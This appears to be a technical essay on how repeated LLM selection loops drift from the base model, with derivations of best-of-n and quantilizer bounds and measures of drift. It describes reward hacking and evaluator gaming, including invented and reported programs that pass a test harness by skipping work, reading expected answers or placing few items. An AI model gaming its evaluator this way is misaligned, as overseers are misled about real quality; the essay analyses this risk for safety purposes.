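# Drift away from the base model under repeated selection, and extremal Goodhart

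## Selection loops, their evaluators and the argument to be tested

A selection loop is a way to get better output from a language model. The model writes candidates, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as material for the next batch. Uses so far have included mathematical constructions, hardware kernels, heuristics, and prompts for other models (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*). The evaluator nearly always measures a proxy for what its users want, and at best the proxy has been checked against what they want on a limited set of outputs. Mathematical results limit how far a single round of selection can move the chosen output from what the model ordinarily writes. It is an open question how much of that protection remains after many rounds.

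### The base model and the proxy

The base model is the language model whose ordinary outputs, given only the task, start the loop and serve as the reference for measuring distance. Many papers use the term only for a model that has had just its first training on large amounts of text. Here, the term also covers a chatbot that has been trained further, if the loop starts from it.

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the text so far, and the probability of a whole output is the product of these probabilities. If every token of a 100-token answer had probability 0.9, the model would produce that exact answer about once in 38,000 tries. Almost any particular long output is therefore rare, even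 an unremarkable one, so "outputs the base model would almost never give" has to mean kinds of output, such as programs that skip most of the work, rather than exact strings.

The proxy is the score a loop selects on. OpenAI gives the usual reason for using one in a post on the mathematics of selection. Having people carefully check whether an answer is helpful or accurate is slow and expensive, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences and optimises that prediction. An LLM judge, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs, can fill the same role. For programs, the proxy is usually a test harness, which is software that runs and grades each candidate. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, applies to all of these.

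How far a proxy can be trusted depends on which outputs people have used to compare it with true quality. Those outputs form the validated region. For a reward model, this region comes from the training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard method, in which developers sample pairs of replies only from the starting model, people mark the reply they prefer, and the reward model learns from those marks.

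### One round of selection

The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed the version it had trained with reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n changes the distribution of final outputs without changing the model. Two quantities describe this change. The density ratio of an output is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the distribution after selection, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

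*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example in which a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, and the proxy prefers one of them. With n = 4, best-of-n selects the other answer only if all four draws produce it, which happens one time in sixteen.

| Answer | Base model | Best-of-4 | Density ratio | Log of ratio |
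|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 1.875 | 0.629 |
| Other | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | −2.079 |

The KL divergence is 0.9375 × 0.629 − 0.0625 × 2.079, or about 0.46 nats. Drawing more candidates raises it towards a limit of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because the preferred answer's probability cannot exceed 1 and its density ratio therefore cannot exceed 2.

The result is different if the preferred answer is rare. Suppose the base model gives it once in a million tries. Best-of-4 then gives it about four times in a million, so the density ratio is almost 4, but the KL divergence is only about 2.5 millionths of a nat because it is an average over all outputs. It therefore helps to have both measures. OpenAI treats the KL divergence as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place overall, while the density ratio shows how much more or less likely a given output has become.

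### Many rounds

In a loop, unlike in best-of-n, the model writes new candidates by working from earlier ones. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that program-evolving systems share. The system stores candidate programs with their scores and picks one or more as parents, usually favouring high scorers. A language model then edits a parent or combines several into a new program. An evaluation function runs the new program, scores it and returns it to the store. A generation is one round of producing variants, scoring them and keeping the best, and the variation step is the part in which the model writes new candidates.

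*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) writes the variation step as a random draw from the model's distribution given the parent, an instruction about the kind of change wanted and, optionally, some other earlier candidates for inspiration. In best-of-n, all n draws come from one fixed distribution, the model's outputs given the task, whereas each draw in a loop comes from a distribution that depends on earlier winners and changes when they do.

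Suppose a courier firm wants a faster program for assigning parcels to vans. An engineer writes a first version and a harness that replays forty past days of deliveries. If the harness follows the design in Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, written for Google's program-evolving system, it has three gates. It first checks that the code is valid and gives invalid code a very large flat penalty. Next, it runs functional tests and counts how many the program passes. Finally, it measures performance, such as speed, and combines the results into a single score for the search to maximise.

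The loop might run for 100 rounds. This is realistic, since Liu and colleagues gave the open systems in their comparison 100 iterations each, and Oved and colleagues ran theirs for 200. In the first round the model tidies the engineer's code. By the hundredth it is editing the result of many earlier edits, and the program may look nothing like what the same model would write if asked directly for a parcel-assignment routine. If none of the forty recorded days included a parcel too heavy for the smaller vans, a variant that never checks weight passes every test and runs a little faster, so it wins its round and becomes a parent. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, describes nearly the same hazard, in which the search exploits whatever the evaluator leaves unmeasured, for instance with fast code that is subtly wrong. Real cases can be much less subtle. On a task that asked for a schedule of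 300 transactions, Oved and colleagues found that the top program had scored five times the baseline by placing only three of them.

Some loops retrain the model on its own winning outputs instead of showing it those outputs in a prompt, and they differ from best-of-n in the same way. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that best-of-n always samples from the base model, while reinforcement learning samples from a model that training keeps changing. They also analyse methods that keep each stage of training close to a reference model and then reset the reference to the latest version. Each stage moves the model only a short way, but over successive resets it can reach the highest-scoring behaviour. Huang and colleagues count this as a merit, which it is when the score is correct, but when the score is flawed, the same process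 moves the model to the behaviour that the flaw overrates most.

### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A single round of selection can move outputs only a limited distance from the base model's distribution. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, and the KL divergence has a ceiling that grows only with the logarithm of n.
2. People checked the proxy on outputs like the base model's.
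3. Repeated selection with variation reaches outputs that the base model, given only the task, would almost never produce.
4. On those outputs the earlier validation puts no limit on the proxy's error, and selection favours the outputs that the proxy over-scores.
5. Checking how likely the outputs are under the base model does not reveal the problem.

Therefore a guarantee that holds for a single round does not carry over to the loop.

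Premises 1 and 2 supply the guarantee. If one base-model output in a million fools the proxy, best-of-100 delivers such an output at most once in ten thousand tries, and a developer can decide whether that rate is acceptable. Premise 3 removes the link between the base model's error rate and the loop's, so the guarantee no longer covers the loop. The loop may still work well, because it can leave the validated region and find excellent programs. It does harm only if premise 4 holds outside that region, and an obvious safeguard misses the harm only if premise 5 holds as well.

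The guarantee does not ensure quality either. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a conference paper that analyzes this kind of sampling with imperfect reward models, warns that simply raising n can make results worse through reward hacking, in which outputs score well by exploiting flaws in the score.

Premise 1 is a theorem. The other premises are empirical claims about particular loops and proxies, so evidence could refute each of them.

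Premise 2 would fail for any loop whose developers had compared the proxy with true quality on late-generation winners as well as on ordinary outputs. Some teams do part of this. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, describes reward models that the developers retrain as each new batch of preference data comes in. The reward models were about 55 to 60% accurate on later batches of ordinary chat data they had not yet seen, while one reached 74% on the newest batch in its own training data. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve users to validate winners on held-out data after the experiment, which can catch a bad final program but happens too late to guide the search.

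It would be strong evidence against premise 3 if plain sampling from the base model produced the same kinds of output as the loop at a similar cost. Oved and colleagues nearly ran this test when they drew 8,000 independent programs per task and compared them with evolved ones at equal spending on tokens. Evolution's best score was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 pairings of task and search method. But they compared only scores, and programs with the same score can be very different, so the result doesn't settle how far the loop moves from the base model.

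Premise 4 fails for any proxy that stays as accurate on the loop's late outputs as on ordinary ones. Ackermann and colleagues describe the opposite in reinforcement learning, where the reward model's score keeps rising while human-judged quality stalls or falls. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in a loop, one program with an inflated score can also dominate the choice of parents and pass its trick to the whole population. But proxies do sometimes stay accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge-based reward over 25,600 samples per training run, using an answer key to determine which answers were right. The average reward never exceeded the true accuracy of the model being trained, even as its answers changed.

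Premise 5 would be false if the base model's probabilities reliably separated over-scored winners from sound ones. There are two probabilities to test. The likelihood given the task is the base model's probability for an output given only the original request. The likelihood given the parent is its probability given both the request and the earlier output being revised. A parcel program from the hundredth round could be very unlikely given the task but quite likely given the parent, because it is a small edit to the program from the ninety-ninth.

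## What lying outside the base model's support means, and how drift is measured

According to premise 3, a loop reaches outputs that the base model would almost never produce from the task alone. People usually describe such outputs as outside the model's support, which is nearly always wrong in the strict sense. In probability theory, the support of a distribution over strings is the set of strings with a probability above zero, and a language model gives every string some probability.

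### Why almost nothing has probability zero

At each step, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is above zero, so every token has a positive probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) that every finite string the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too. For example, a page of random punctuation has a positive probability as the answer to any question.

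Training pushes language models to leave a little probability on every word. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), Hewitt, Manning and Liang explain that the training penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. They treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform distribution that supplies the extra probability. Over a long output, even a little extra probability makes errors likely. If one thousandth of the probability at each step is on words that don't belong, a 1,000-token answer contains at least one of them about 63% of the time.

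Many systems therefore truncate the distribution they sample from. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both give all other tokens a probability of exactly zero, so a truncated model does have a strict support. But that support can exclude ordinary text. Hewitt and colleagues note that GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document's opening word "Donald". Top-p sampling at 0.95 then removes every other continuation, so a story that opens with "Donald Duck" falls outside the support. The support can also include strings so improbable that nobody will ever see them, because each of their tokens survives truncation.

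### Effective support and the sampling budget

A more useful definition is the model's effective support, which is the set of kinds of output whose total probability is above a small threshold, ε. The threshold applies to kinds of output, such as all programs that use a certain method, because almost any particular long string has a low probability. If a kind has total probability s, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − s)^n, so the chance that they contain at least one example is 1 − (1 − s)^n.

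| Base model's rate for this kind of output (s) | 100 samples | 8,192 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0008% | 0.1% |

Detection becomes likely once n reaches about 1/s. If n samples contain no example, the same formula gives an upper limit on s. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 samples with no example, the limit is 0.00037, or about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. The limit at that confidence level is generally close to 3/n, so it takes about three million samples with no example to conclude that a kind of output is rarer than one in a million.

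Sampling n outputs gives almost no information about how far below 1/n a probability is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that events with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ look the same because the count is almost always zero for both. One alternative is importance sampling, which samples from a distribution that makes the event more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. They tested it on very small language models, using events with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the events, and importance sampling gave the best estimates. However, they estimated probabilities over random inputs to a model that always picks its top token. A selection loop involves probabilities over random outputs for one fixed task, so importance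 sampling would need to be tested separately there.

There is no natural value for ε. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that with heavy use, even very improbable outputs can become certain to appear eventually. An output with a probability of one in ten million is outside the effective support for an engineer who samples a thousand programs, but a service that returns a billion answers will produce it about a hundred times. A sensible ε is therefore somewhat below 1/N, where N is the number of outputs that will be drawn.

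An absolute threshold is also a poor measure of losses. If a kind of output falls from 2% of a model's answers to 0.1%, it is still well above an ε of one in 10,000. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses a relative threshold for this reason. It forecasts the chance that a model's coverage of a group of rare outputs drops below a set fraction of its original level.

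### How far reinforcement learning extends the effective support

Wu and colleagues measured changes in effective support directly, though for questions instead of outputs. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that an automatic checker accepts. A question is accessible to a model if s, the probability that one sampled response passes the check, is above ε. They can't observe s, so they count a question as within a model's support if at least one of n responses passes. They call a question preserved if the models before and after training both solve it, gained if only the trained model does, lost if only the original model does, and out of support if neither does.

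The version of October 2026 compares eight pairs of models, five of which appear below.

| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Out of support | Gained, as a share of the trained model's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 2.0% |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 1.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 1.0% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.6% |
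| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 9.8% |

All eight lost more questions than they gained. In the six comparisons of language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes. Training still raised the 1.5B model's first-attempt accuracy on a hard graph-colouring task from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts per question, both the base and trained models solved every question. Training had mostly raised the probability of answers that the base model could already find.

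Which category a question falls into depends on how many attempts each model gets. On a different graph-colouring task, the base model solved 19% of the questions with 64 attempts, and the trained model solved all of them. With 4,096 attempts the base model solved 90%, so most of the questions that had counted as gained now counted as preserved. Chance also affects the categories. The OLMo comparison used only 256 responses per question, and a question with an unchanged success rate of one in 256 would be counted as gained or lost almost half the time. Chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can explain some of OLMo's 83 gains but not why every pair shows a net loss.

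These results count against premise 3 if selection in a loop also mainly raises the probability of what the base model could already do. They may not carry over, for three reasons. The rewards came from checking answers, which left a much smaller gap between score and quality to exploit than a learned proxy would. The counts also cover only which questions a model can solve, and a trained model can solve the same questions as the base model with text the base model would hardly ever write. Finally, the result depends on the training recipe. With the same base model and dataset, Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused a net loss on four of six benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, caused no net loss on any.

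They also prove a result that shows why strict support is the wrong measure of drift. Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, and training finds the exact optimum with a penalty on KL divergence from a fixed base model. Training then multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. No answer enters or leaves the strict support. But if the correct answers start with a combined probability of one in 100,000 and the factor is 50,000, the model goes from almost never solving the question to solving it half the time.

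### Support, validation and quality

The base model's effective support, the proxy's validated region and the set of good outputs are different sets, and any of them can contain outputs that another lacks. It is easy to confuse them and assume that if the base model rarely writes an output, nobody has checked the proxy's score on it, and that the output is therefore bad. Some invented cases from the courier firm show how the sets differ.

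| Inside | Outside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective support | Validated region | One fresh program in 5,000 reads the expected answers from the harness's own files. Engineers compared scores with real deliveries for 200 fresh programs, and none of the 200 did this. |
| Validated region | Effective support | A dispatcher writes a peculiar program by hand, and engineers try it on the road to see whether its score was right. |
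| Effective support | Good outputs | The model's first drafts often leave vans half empty. |
| Good outputs | Effective support | A program built on a new mathematical shortcut saves a tenth of the fuel, and the base model would write it once in a billion tries. |
| Validated region | Good outputs | A program crashes on public holidays. The harness gave it a low score, and engineers confirmed that it deserved one. |
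| Good outputs | Validated region | The winner of the hundredth round works well, but nobody has yet compared the score with real deliveries for programs of its type. |

The validated region contains many bad outputs, since validation requires only that people know how the proxy scores them. Leaving the effective support isn't necessarily bad either, because a firm runs a loop in the hope of finding the billion-to-one program in the fourth row. The danger in premise 4 comes from leaving the validated region. Under premise 2, the proxy was validated on outputs like the base model's, which connects the validated region to the effective support.

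Even then, some outputs can fall inside the search's effective support but outside the validated region before any drift has taken place. If people validate a proxy on m random outputs from the base model, they will probably see only the kinds of output that occur at a rate above about 1/m. If they check 1,000 outputs, they will miss a kind that occurs once in 10,000 about 90% of the time, but a search that samples 100,000 candidates will draw it about ten times.

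### Likelihood given the task and likelihood given the parent

In a loop, a candidate has a likelihood given the task, when the base model sees only the original request, and a likelihood given the parent, when it also sees the earlier version. In the program-evolving systems that Liang and colleagues describe, the model replies with a patch, a set of edits that the system applies to the parent's code, so the model's own probability is for the patch. Finding the likelihood given the task requires running the finished program through the base model separately, without the parent in the prompt.

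The two can be far apart. Take an invented chain in which the model revises a parcel program to make it faster.

1. The first draft sends each parcel to the nearest van with room. The model replaces the repeated distance calculations with a stored table. It makes this kind of edit in 30% of its attempts.
2. It then stores finished assignments as well, so that the program can reuse them when the same set of parcels comes up again. From the new parent, 20% of its edits do this.
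3. The harness replays the same forty days in every round, so by now the assignment routine never runs during tests. The model deletes it as dead code, as it does in 10% of attempts from this parent.

The result is a lookup table for forty past days, and it can't assign new parcels. Suppose the base model would write such a program from the task alone once in a million tries. The chain produces one with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or six in a thousand, even without selection for speed. The probabilities differ because each parent changes what the model is asked to continue.

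Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) formally describe this kind of process in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence, or translate it into another language and back, giving them only a fixed prompt and the latest version each time. A transition rule P gives the probability of each possible next sentence given the current one. If X is the distribution of starting sentences, the distribution after t steps is XPᵗ. For revisions of a first draft, X is the base model's distribution given the task, P gives the likelihood of each revision given its parent draft, and drift is the difference between XPᵗ and X.

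By a standard theorem, the KL divergence between two distributions can't increase when both pass through the same rule P. This doesn't limit how far a chain can drift from its own starting point, because the theorem compares two chains after the same number of steps. If P leaves some distribution unchanged, the theorem implies that a chain never gets further from that distribution, which may itself be far from anything the base model would write given the task. With selection, P alone no longer describes the loop, because a candidate's survival depends on its competitors.

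### Measuring drift generation by generation

Any measure of distance can compare an output with its parent or with the start of the run, and the two comparisons can disagree. Geng and colleagues compute both. In one of their chains, the model Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" at every step. Each version differed from its parent, but after six rounds the chain was back at its starting sentence. In the parcel chain, each of the three steps is modest, but all of them lead away from the first draft. Premise 3 is about distance from the start, where the start means everything the base model would write for the task, not only the first draft.

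**Log-probability per token.** This is the base model's log-probability for an output given the task, divided by the number of tokens in the output. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative of this figure. Computing either requires one pass of the base model per output and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, measured how a model's output changed over generations. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage in the training set, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process, without selecting outputs by score. They then measured how likely each later generation's text was under the first model. More and more of the text was very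 likely, but a long tail also appeared of text that, in their judgement, the first model would never have produced. An average over all outputs can hide such a tail, so it is better to look at the whole distribution.

Perplexity also responds to things other than drift. Wu and colleagues used a 1.5B base model to score two stronger models' reasoning on questions from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. On questions that neither the base model nor its trained version had solved, perplexity was 8.76 for Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning and 1.82 for DeepSeek-R1's. The base model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that model's outputs, so much of the difference is likely due to familiar style.

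Probabilities for very unusual text may also be poor estimates. Hewitt and colleagues show an extreme case with a simple model that predicts each word from counts of five-word phrases. Once a word appears that never followed the previous four in the training data, the model has no useful counts for the next words. Modern models generalise far better, but their probabilities also come from training on mostly ordinary text.

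Length distorts both the total and the average log-probability. The total falls with almost every added token, so any long program looks far from the base model. The average can hide a few very improbable tokens. Suppose an ordinary program of 2,000 tokens has a log-probability of −0.1 per token, and a second program is the same except for 20 tokens at −6 each. The average moves only from −0.10 to −0.16, but the second program is less probable by a factor of about 10⁵¹. Shumailov and colleagues avoided differences in length by working with blocks of 64 tokens.

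**Estimated KL divergence.** KL divergence describes a whole distribution, so estimating it requires many outputs from the same generation and the probability of each under both the base model and the process that produced it. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that it cannot be computed exactly because it is a sum over infinitely many strings. The common estimate draws outputs from the new distribution and averages their log density ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL divergence never is. In the earlier example of best-of-4 with two equally likely answers, an estimate from one draw has a one in sixteen chance of being −2.08 nats, although the true value is 0.46.

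Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by calculating the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled output, then adding up these values. The estimate is still correct on average, and its variance is never higher than before. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, this estimate was the most stable of those they compared.

This works for a loop that retrains its model. In a loop that only changes the prompt, nobody can calculate the probability that a given program appears in generation 20, because it depends on every possible line of parents and on which competitors each parent beat. One can still measure how far the variation step's output distribution, given a particular parent, is from the base model's distribution given the task. Averaging this divergence over many parents gives an upper bound on the KL divergence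 of the new candidates as a group from the base model, but it leaves out the selection that follows. Best-of-n sampling from the base model is easier to measure, because a formula that depends only on n gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues also propose a closer estimate that needs only n and the base model's probability for the selected output, but neither the formula nor the estimate covers several generations.

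Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small despite a rare but extreme change. It also grows with length, since it is a sum over positions. A shift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats in a 200-token answer and 100 nats in a 2,000-token program. Dividing by length removes this effect but can again hide large changes at a few decisive tokens.

Another way to measure drift is to give the base model only the task and sample until it produces an output of the same kind as the loop's. If this takes about 1/s attempts on average, the base model produces that kind of output at a rate of about s. This measure is the closest to the definition of effective support, and it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

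Counting matches among fresh samples requires a rule for what counts as a match. Oved and colleagues' 8,000 independent programs per task could serve as the fresh samples, but matching by score would treat an honest program and a cheating one as the same if their scores agreed. Matching by method requires a person or a second program to identify each program's method. If none of the n samples matches, the result is only an upper limit of about 3/n on the probability of a match. Length matters only indirectly, because longer programs contain more design choices and a strict rule requires more of them to agree. If ten independent choices each agree half the time, only one fresh program in 1,024 will, on average, agree on all ten.

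If every output in a generation belongs to a kind that the base model produces at rate s, the generation's KL divergence from the base model is at least ln(1/s) nats, which is 13.8 nats for a rate of one in a million. For rates too low to measure by sampling directly, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a method that splits a rare event into a series of rising score levels and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. If one in ten samples passes each of nine levels, the event has a probability of one in a billion. The method reaches rare outputs much as a selection loop does, by building on samples that have already got part of the way.

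**Edit distance and structural distance** need only the texts and, for programs, software that can read their structure. The simplest version counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one program into the other. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) divide this count by length to compare successive programs. They also reduce each program to a skeleton, which keeps the loops, conditions and overall arrangement but replaces details such as "turn left" with a general label. By counting distinct programs and distinct skeletons separately, they found chains that kept producing new programs while returning to the same few skeletons.

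A large edit distance doesn't mean that an output is improbable. Renaming every variable changes much of a program's text, yet the base model might have written either version. Conversely, deleting one line that checks a parcel's weight changes what the program does but adds little edit distance. Growth also increases edit distance. If a 1,000-token program contains a 200-token one unchanged, the distance between them is 800 tokens, or 0.8 after division by the longer length. Gurkan and colleagues capped the depth of the programs in their non-LLM comparison because unlimited growth would have inflated the number of distinct programs. It also helps to compare the distance from a loop's program to the nearest of several hundred fresh ones with the distances between the fresh programs.

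**Embedding distance.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings should receive similar lists. Geng and colleagues include one embedding-based measure, BERTScore, among several that count shared words or characters. BERTScore can treat "begins" and "commences" as nearly the same, while a count of identical words can't. It needs a separate embedding model, whose distances may be least reliable on text unfamiliar to that model, including the strange outputs that matter most here. The distance may again be too small to reveal the missing weight check, because the two programs are about the same thing. A single embedding of a long output blurs local changes, and many embedding models ignore everything beyond a maximum length. Geng and colleagues also record the ratio of each version's length to that of the version before, which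 shows when a change in another measure may mostly reflect growth in length.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They describe the best parcel program in a loop that prompts a fixed model. A fresh program counts as a match if it uses the same method and scores at least as well. The KL figures assume that every program in the generation is the same kind as the best one.

| Measure (invented figures) | Generation 0 | Generation 5 | Generation 20 |
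|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 400 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Total log-probability given the task, in nats | −100 | −168 | −312 |
| Log-probability per token given the task | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Log-probability per token given the parent | no parent | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Fresh samples needed for a match | 5 | 3,000 | no match in 100,000 |
| KL divergence, lower limit from the matches, in nats | 0 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
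| Edit distance from the parent, divided by length | no parent | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Edit distance from generation 0, divided by length | 0 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Embedding distance from generation 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The total log-probability falls by 212 nats over the run, but 200 of those come from the program's greater length. Per token, the program of generation 20 is slightly more likely than that of generation 5, so an engineer who watched only this figure would think the loop had turned back towards the base model. The figures relative to the parent give even less sign of drift. Over the same run, however, the base model goes from matching the program once in five tries to not matching it in 100,000. This last result bears most directly on premise 3, but it requires a lot of sampling. At 400 tokens per program, that single entry takes 40 million tokens, and it shows only that the base model's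 rate is probably below three in 100,000.

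## What a single round of selection guarantees

In best-of-n selection, the number of draws alone limits drift from the base model, so the drift can be bounded without measuring it. No output can become more than n times as probable as it was under the base model, and the KL divergence from the base model cannot exceed ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Both limits hold for any proxy, even one designed to pick the worst answers.

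### The limit on the density ratio

Best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produced it. If the base model gives that output with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws produces it is at most n × p, so the density ratio is at most n. The same bound holds for any set of outputs, such as all parcel programs that never check weight. With n = 16, an error that occurs in one in a million of the base model's outputs can occur in at most 16 in a million after selection.

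An error gets close to that rate only if the proxy scores it above nearly everything else. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution of the selected output, which also covers lower-scoring errors. If a share u of the base model's outputs score below some level, all n draws score below it with probability uⁿ. Differentiating this shows that a rare output at that level is about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely after selection as under the base model.

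| Share of base-model outputs that score below the error | Density ratio under best-of-16 | Error rate after selection, if it was one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0005 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 83% | 1.0 | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 in a million |
| 99% | 13.8 | 13.8 in a million |
| 99.99% | 16.0 | 16 in a million |

Best-of-16 makes an error rarer unless the proxy ranks outputs containing it in about the top sixth. A proxy can therefore mis-score many mediocre outputs without doing much harm, as long as it doesn't rank bad ones near the top.

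The limit is a multiple of the base rate, so it is of little use when errors are common. If one fresh program in ten skips the weight check, the limit is 16 times that rate, or 160%. If the proxy ranks such programs highest, selection will return one about 81% of the time.

### The limit on KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, so it can't exceed ln n if no ratio exceeds n. It is less than ln n because the winner is usually below the top of the ranking. The density ratio at rank u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the highest of n random ranks between 0 and 1, the average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats.

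| n | Largest density ratio | KL limit in nats | Highest rate for a one-in-a-million error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 4 in a million |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 16 in a million |
| 256 | 256 | 4.55 | 256 in a million |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.0 | 6 in 100 |

The calculation treats ranks as continuous, which assumes that no single output has a noticeable probability. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper limit, although many papers used it as an exact value for every model. An output with a noticeable probability takes up a whole block of ranks, and merging ranks into blocks can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

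They also show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ at one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is almost exact for long programs. It is much less accurate for short answers. When they asked Gemma 9B, a Google model, questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already too high at about n = 20. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n, although the true KL divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

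Selection can still change the output after the KL divergence levels off. In one example, a model has five possible outputs, and the one with the highest score has a probability of one in 10,000. The KL divergence levels off early, then rises again when n approaches 10,000 and the search begins to find that output.

An overestimate is harmless in a guarantee, but it matters more in comparisons between methods, where the formula can make best-of-n look further from the base model than it is.

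The limit on the density ratio constrains rare errors far more tightly than the limit on the KL divergence does. If a selection method is known only to stay within 1.84 nats of the base model, it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million error to about one in six by putting all of that change into one kind of output. Best-of-16 has the same KL limit but can't raise the probability above 16 in a million. When proxy errors are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence is an even weaker protection.

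### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed a type of AI agent, which she called a quantilizer, around a limit on the density ratio. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes the design. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, which serves as the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

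Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as probable, and every other action gets probability zero. Suppose each action also causes some harm that the utility function leaves out. The expected harm is the sum of each action's harm times its probability. Since no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, neither does the expected harm, even if nobody knows what the harm is. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 causes at most 100 times.

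Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same protection achieves a higher expected utility. If any action could be harmful, the rule must keep every action's probability to at most 1/q times its base probability. Within that limit, expected utility is highest when the rule gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed until the total reaches one, as a quantilizer does.

A language model can act as a quantilizer by sampling outputs until one passes a score threshold that a fraction q of its outputs pass. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure, which they call rewind-and-repeat. Their formulas allow a comparison with best-of-16. The win rate in this comparison is the chance that a selected output scores higher on the proxy than a fresh base-model output.

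| | Best-of-16 | Quantilizer with q = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 16 | 16 |
| KL divergence in nats | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| Win rate on the proxy | 94.1% | 96.9% |

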